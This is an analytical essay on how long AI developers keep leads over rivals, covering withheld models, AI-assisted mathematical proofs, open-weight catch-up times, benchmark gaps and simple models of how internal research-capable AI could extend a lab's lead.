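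On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that the company was working towards releasing the model. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning but not the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Rivals learned a great deal about which problems such a model can solve, but they got very little to train on, since 722 papers contain far less text than the millions of answers that distillers collected from Claude.

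On 10 August, before OpenAI began training its unreleased model, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is also a Millennium problem, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It holds that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

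On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code, and within a day independent mathematicians had run several proof-checkers on it and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its library have verified the Riemann proof. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof, and its president expected the assessment to take a long time, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

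The Riemann hypothesis allows a direct comparison of the two companies' published work. The hypothesis states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. OpenAI's October release reportedly included a proof that no zeros have real part greater than 7/8. A proof made with Anthropic's Claude went much further and came six and a half weeks after that release, about ten weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

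These dates may make Anthropic's model look more capable than it is. Alpöge, an expert, guided the work for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*. He built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a substitute for a step that doesn't carry over to whole numbers, although he says Claude far outpaced him towards the end. One famous proof also does not show that Claude could produce hundreds of results with a few hours' computation each. Alpöge's announcement did not make clear whether he had used an unreleased version of Claude or one that customers could buy.

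### How much the missing product matters

| Withheld model | Public result | Closed rival | Open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | July 2025 | same month (Google DeepMind) | 4 months (DeepSeek) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 1 month (OpenAI) | probably more than 3 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | about 2.5 months (Anthropic, on famous problems) | none known |

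Rivals with closed models took 12 months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI sold from the first day. They matched these withheld models much faster. Secrecy can't have sped them up, so something else must have changed. By 2025 several companies with large budgets were working on the same problems, and each was likely to have something similar nearly ready when another made an announcement.

The toy model can take account of this. It assumed that rediscovery alone would end a secret after 12 months. If rediscovery takes only three months, a secret lasts

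1 / (1/18 + 1/3 + 1/9) = 2 months

with the product on sale and 2.6 months without it. Withholding the product then adds about 17 days, where it added more than three months under the old assumption. The faster rivals find things for themselves, the less there is to gain from denying them a look.

A company that withholds a model still has to protect it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that unreleased models are the most attractive targets for spies, because a spy who wants to reach the frontier rather than follow it has to steal a model before its release. It cites a July 2025 case in which a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

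The table includes only models that their developers chose to announce. A company that said nothing might keep its lead longer, as GCHQ did, but companies have strong reasons to announce their work. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof within about two weeks of starting to train the model, whereas GPT-4 stayed private for seven months after its main training run.

### A hidden model that does research

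Withholding a model could matter more if the model helps build its successor. The developer would then progress faster than rivals who lack the model, and might use the extra progress to build a still better one. Delaney and Acharya expected companies to keep such systems internal because selling them would speed up competitors' research too.

Researchers are divided on whether companies will keep research-capable models internal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. The factors participants mentioned most often were preserving a competitive advantage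 (12 interviews) and the shortage of computing power (10). One participant estimated that $100,000 of computation might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, so a lab could gain more from using its chips for research than from serving customers.

The main counterargument, also raised in ten interviews, was that labs have to show investors growing revenue. A start-up founder thought his colleagues overrated the chance that companies would hold models back. The possibility that governments would intervene came up in seven interviews.

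The sample is small and not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only seven of the 25 who agreed worked at a frontier lab at the time. They chose some participants for having published on AI systems that improve themselves. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The results show reasonably well which arguments researchers find persuasive, but they are a poor basis for predicting what companies will do.

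Even if companies do keep such models internal, the gain depends on how much faster the research goes and how long the company has the tool to itself. If a hidden model makes a lab's algorithmic progress k times as fast for d months, and efficiency would otherwise triple each year, the lab's lead grows by

d × (k − 1) × ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.41 × d × (k − 1) months.

A lab that doubled its speed for one month, roughly as long as Mythos was the only model to have completed AISI's simulated attack, would gain 12 days. If it kept up that speed for two and a half months, it would gain a month.

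The gain could also compound, because a lab with a longer lead has the next tool to itself for longer. If a lab would have a three-month lead without such help, and each lead becomes the period of exclusive use for the next generation, the lead settles at 3 / (1 − 0.41 × (k − 1)) months, as long as the denominator is positive.

| Research speed with the hidden model | Lead after many generations |
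|---|---|
| unchanged | 3 months |
| 1.35 times | 3.5 months |
| 2 times | 5 months |
| 3 times | 16 months |
| 3.5 times or more | grows without limit |

Modest acceleration of research lengthens the lab's lead a little, but above about 3.5 times the lead grows indefinitely. The calculation assumes that the extra progress never leaks and that rivals have no research tools of their own. Both assumptions exaggerate the lead, so the true threshold is probably higher.

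The most useful figures from a real lab come from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It also found no sustained twofold acceleration. These findings are consistent, because if the work Claude led had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old speed, research would have run 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. This is not a strict limit, since Claude presumably also speeds up work that people lead. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and those ratings may be unreliable.

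At that speed, the calculated lead grows from 3 months to 3.5. The share's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more concerning than the 26% itself. If the share kept growing, the acceleration could pass the range in which leads stay bounded, though the work that Claude does not yet lead may be the hardest to hand over.

The mathematical results have sharpened the disagreement about how soon that might happen. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, including improvements to AI itself. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI research differs from mathematics in at least one practical way. A computer can check a proof with fairly little computation, but a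 lab has to train models to test a new training method, which takes chips and time however clever the researcher is.

Withholding also has a cost in computing power. A lab that loses so much revenue that it can afford 10% less computation falls behind by

12 × ln(1 / 0.9) / ln 15 ≈ 0.47 months,

or about two weeks, which is slightly more than it would gain from a month alone with a tool that doubled its speed. One participant in the interviews predicted how companies would avoid this choice. They would train a large model, never sell it, and use it to teach the smaller, cheaper models that they do sell. Customers would keep paying, and rivals could study and copy only the weaker models.

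## What the measured gaps between developers show

The table below puts the cases together, with catch-up times counted from the first public sign of each technique.

| Case | What the owner withheld | Pre-release period | First rival | First open-weight match | Likeliest channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography (1970) | everything | almost 28 years | found the idea about 5 years after GCHQ, before any public sign | – | independent rediscovery |
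| GPT-3 (2020) | weights, code, dataset | about 7 months (a guess) | 7 months | 23 months or more | published paper |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | full method, for 7 months | at least 3 months | 5.5 months, less accurate | – | conference talk |
| GPT-4 (2023) | nearly everything | 5–7 months | 12 months | 13–16 months | published research and more chips |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | code and weights | unknown | 4 months | 4–6 months | detailed paper |
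| o1 (2024) | method, raw reasoning | 10 months, if Q* was the same method | 2–4 months | 4 months | seeing the product, then rediscovery |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model (2025) | model and method | a few months at most | same month | 4 months | parallel work |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | model and method | 1–2 months | 1 month | more than 3 months | parallel work |
| OpenAI's mathematics model (2026) | model and method | about 2 weeks | 2.5 months | none known | parallel work |

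The entries are only roughly comparable. The 7-month gap for GPT-3 ends when DeepMind finished training its rival model, while most of the others end when a rival model became public. For GPT-3 and o1, at least half of the lead over the first rival came before rivals had anything to copy.

The nine cases are also a biased sample because they leave out the best-kept secrets. Averages over all the leading models avoid this bias, but they measure capability gaps, not algorithmic leads.

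### How far behind the open models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with the best models of any kind, because outsiders can test both. In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to match each new best score on its capabilities index. The lag averaged 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the headline figure was three months. An open model counted as having caught up if statistical noise could explain the difference, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, matched GPT-4's 126 after about 14 months. The gap varied a lot, and in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

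For January to May 2026, Epoch AI used a slightly different procedure and estimated a gap of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the whole index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

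That is a lenient test, since a model can pass it by coming out ahead one time in 20. If the open model has to have the higher score, the average lag grows to six months. There is another way to check the figure. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. This gives

12 × 8 / 14 ≈ 6.9 months.

So four months is at the low end of what the index supports.

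The day-by-day procedure also starts counting later than the case table does, because it counts from the date when the frontier moved past a level rather than the date when it first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, more than the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier. But the frontier stayed near GPT-5's level for some time, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score only five months before Kimi reached it. The two ways of counting differ by more than three months for this model.

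The measured gap also depends on which followers are counted. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The average lag for open-weight models is shorter, partly because it includes Meta's Llama models, which are American. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the open-weight lag at about a year, but most of the gaps it could observe by then came from the years of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

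### The SemiAnalysis comparison

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks with tools. For each era they combined results from a few benchmarks into one score and measured how long an open model took to beat the era's first leading closed model. Open models took 8.5 months to pass o1 and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they regard as the start of the agent era. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, which would make it about 17 months in the first era.

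The 8.5 months for o1 is twice the figure in the case table. On these reasoning benchmarks, DeepSeek's R1 was 12.1 points behind o1 in January 2025 and did not catch up until its May update. The benchmarks included Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very obscure academic questions, and R1 was weak on factual knowledge. The four-month figure is the better measure for contest mathematics, but the longer one is probably better for general ability.

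The halving is less convincing, because it rests on three points and depends on which model opens each era. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on their own benchmarks, and an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. In the first era, they count Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, as the model that caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Mixtral had come close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on Epoch AI's index seven months earlier. Starting the last era with GPT-5.2 and counting Mixtral as the first era's catch-up would make the sequence roughly 10, 8.5 and 6 months, which is a decline but not a halving.

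Other measures conflict even on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found nearly the opposite: the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The two releases were less than a month apart, so these results are weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

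### Why public benchmarks flatter the followers

In that comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap depended on whether the questions were public. Open models trailed the closed frontier by about 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on the eight with private questions, so public benchmarks may understate the gap almost twofold. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones.

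The private figure could be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where faulty installations can lower the scores. Closed labs may also have seen some of the supposedly private questions, since testers have to send them to the labs' own services. I expect neither problem explains the whole difference, but nobody has measured their effects.

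Estimates of how far a single model lags can vary widely. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, yaroslavvb calculates a lag of 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek conceded a lag of 3 to 6 months in its own technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated about 8 months.

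Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a similar dispute in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on the voting site Arena. It also beat Fable 5, a model about five weeks older, on the SemiAnalysis composite, though Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. On Epoch AI's index it was 5 points behind, or about four months at the recent rate of progress. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

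Gaps in percentage points are worse evidence than gaps in months. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that if a score has an upper limit, the difference between a developer whose compute grows quickly and one whose compute grows slowly must eventually shrink to zero. A benchmark marked out of 100 has such a limit, so the scores converge even if the follower never gets closer in compute. By their estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A leader at 98% and a follower at 96% are two points apart, but at 15× a year that difference is worth

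12 × ln 90 / ln 15 ≈ 20 months.

The 90-fold figure comes from an idealised formula that treats each word of an answer as an independent chance of error, so the 20-month figure is only an illustration. This is less of a problem for Epoch AI's index, because the index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute.

### What the MIT study can separate

None of these measurements explains why the followers are behind. The MIT study of "secret sauce" by Mertens and colleagues is the most careful attempt to do so. For each of 809 models, they fitted the equation

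ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b log₁₀ C + d + v + e.

Here y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, after a correction for guessing. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The other terms are as follows:

- C is training compute, which they calculated with the usual rule of six times parameters times tokens. The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scored 50% would score 69%.
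- d depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and stands for progress that the whole field shares.
- v depends on the developer. This is the "secret sauce", measured against a group of small developers.
- e is whatever remains, and belongs to the individual model.

Dividing d or v by b converts it to an equivalent amount of compute. For the last period d is 0.69, so shared progress since the first period had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

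Mertens and colleagues split the variation between the terms using a Shapley decomposition, which adds the terms to the equation in every possible order and averages each term's contribution. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance, and 47% was specific to individual models. Company effects explained 14–18% in the main results and up to 34% in some subsets.

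The 80–90% figure is the share of a top model's performance that the equation attributes to compute, and it rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. This is good evidence about why models improved over time, but it is little evidence about why one lab was ahead of another in a given month, which is what secrecy would affect.

The nearly 5,000-fold rise in compute also depends on two questionable endpoints. The comparison starts with Llama 2 70B as the best model of the first period, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. It ends with GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 operations, an outsider's estimate that is eight times Epoch AI's figure for xAI's later Grok 4. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outsider's estimates and still found that compute dominated.

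The company effects are very uncertain for the most secretive labs. The last column of the table converts each effect into compute.

| Developer | Company effect (v) | Standard error | Equivalent compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61× |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61× |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13× |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10× |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9× |
| Alibaba | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7× |
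| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6× |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5× |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2× |

Within two standard errors, OpenAI's estimated multiplier ranges from about a fifth to more than 500. This range is too wide to show whether OpenAI's methods were better than a typical small developer's, let alone Google's. The estimates for xAI and Anthropic have the same problem.

Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest well-measured company effects. Microsoft releases the weights of its small phi models and trained them partly on text written by larger models, so its efficiency advantage is real but not very secret. Mertens and colleagues include good datasets, teacher models and engineering in the company effect, and they found the advantage mostly in small, cheap models. Even so, they argue that the proprietary part is big enough to suggest that technology spreads more slowly than people often assume.

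The analysis estimates one effect per developer for the whole period from October 2022 to March 2025, so the effect of a short-lived secret would appear in the model-specific remainders. Those remainders are large. After the adjustments, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The main analysis also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, the clearest recent example of a withheld method. When the researchers included them, the company share hardly changed, but progress at the frontier depended less on compute.

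### A tenfold deficit and a four-month gap

The study can't isolate short-lived secrets, but a cruder calculation can estimate how far behind followers should be given how much less compute they use. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5, 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the Chinese models used between a seventh and an eleventh as much, or roughly a tenth. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a tenfold compute deficit alone should put followers about 10 months behind, as calculated earlier. Most measured lags are shorter, so the followers must have made up some of the deficit with better efficiency. A lag of g months corresponds to a shortfall in effective compute of 15^(g/12). For a four-month lag the shortfall is 2.5-fold, so followers recovered a factor of about 4 through efficiency. For an eight-month lag it is 6.1-fold, so they recovered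 only about 1.6.

This is a net figure. If the leaders also have hidden methods that the followers lack, the followers must have recovered more than this from other sources to end up where they are. Measured in months, the terms simply add up:

lag = compute deficit + leaders' hidden methods − followers' gains.

Distillation is the followers' best-known source of gains. If it cuts the compute needed by a factor of three to five, as assumed earlier, it is worth 5 to 7 months. The last column of the table shows how much that leaves for hidden methods.

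| Measured lag | Shortfall in effective compute | Efficiency recovered, net | Room for hidden methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5× | 4.1× | 0–1 month |
| 6 months | 3.9× | 2.6× | 1–3 months |
| 8 months | 6.1× | 1.6× | 3–5 months |
| 10 months | 9.5× | 1.0× | 5–7 months |

People disagree about the effect of secrecy partly because they trust different benchmarks. Epoch AI's four-month estimate implies that the leaders' secrets add almost nothing to their lead over these followers, while the private benchmarks imply that they may add several months.

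All the inputs are rough. Epoch AI marks its GPT-5 estimate "speculative". If the deficit is sevenfold, it accounts for only 8.6 months of lag, so hidden methods could explain more of the total. If algorithmic progress is 2× a year instead of 3×, effective compute grows tenfold a year and a tenfold deficit accounts for 12 months. If progress is 10× a year, the same deficit accounts for 7 months, and an eight-month lag would mean that the followers were slightly less efficient than the leaders, even with distillation. The last column also counts anything else the leaders do better, such as data and engineering, as a hidden method.

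### The trace a lasting secret would leave

A lab with a valuable, lasting secret should stay ahead of rivals with similar compute for several generations of models. The leading closed labs don't show this pattern. Between February and April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 on the capabilities index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Meta's Muse Spark 155.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 158.2. The range is 3.1 points, which is less than three months of progress and well inside the uncertainty of the individual scores.

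Labs with close scores may still have secrets. Each could have different ones of similar value, which would cancel out in a comparison between them but still put them all ahead of outsiders. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Know-how that moves between American labs as people change jobs would produce this result, but so would better access to chips.

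A secret should also let its owner reach a given score with less compute than other developers need. The one suggestive case is xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month apart in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly eight times as many as GPT-5. With equal methods, xAI should have been about nine months ahead, but Grok 4 scored 147.4 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. If these figures are right, OpenAI's methods were worth at least nine months more than xAI's. But both compute estimates are speculative, and one pair of models can't show whether the advantage lasted.

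The open-weight record looks more like a series of short secrets. A closed lab opens a gap with a new kind of model, as OpenAI did with o1, and followers close it within months while the leaders work on the next advance. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same cycle. Repeated short secrets would keep followers a few months behind indefinitely, even if no single secret lasted. A constant shortage of chips among followers would have the same effect, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the average lag.

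These lags all start at a public release, so they leave out the time a model spends inside the company, which was about seven months for GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. If a follower trails by four to eight months in public and the leader holds its models back for nearly four months, the follower is eight to twelve months behind the leader's private work, minus however long the follower holds back its own models.
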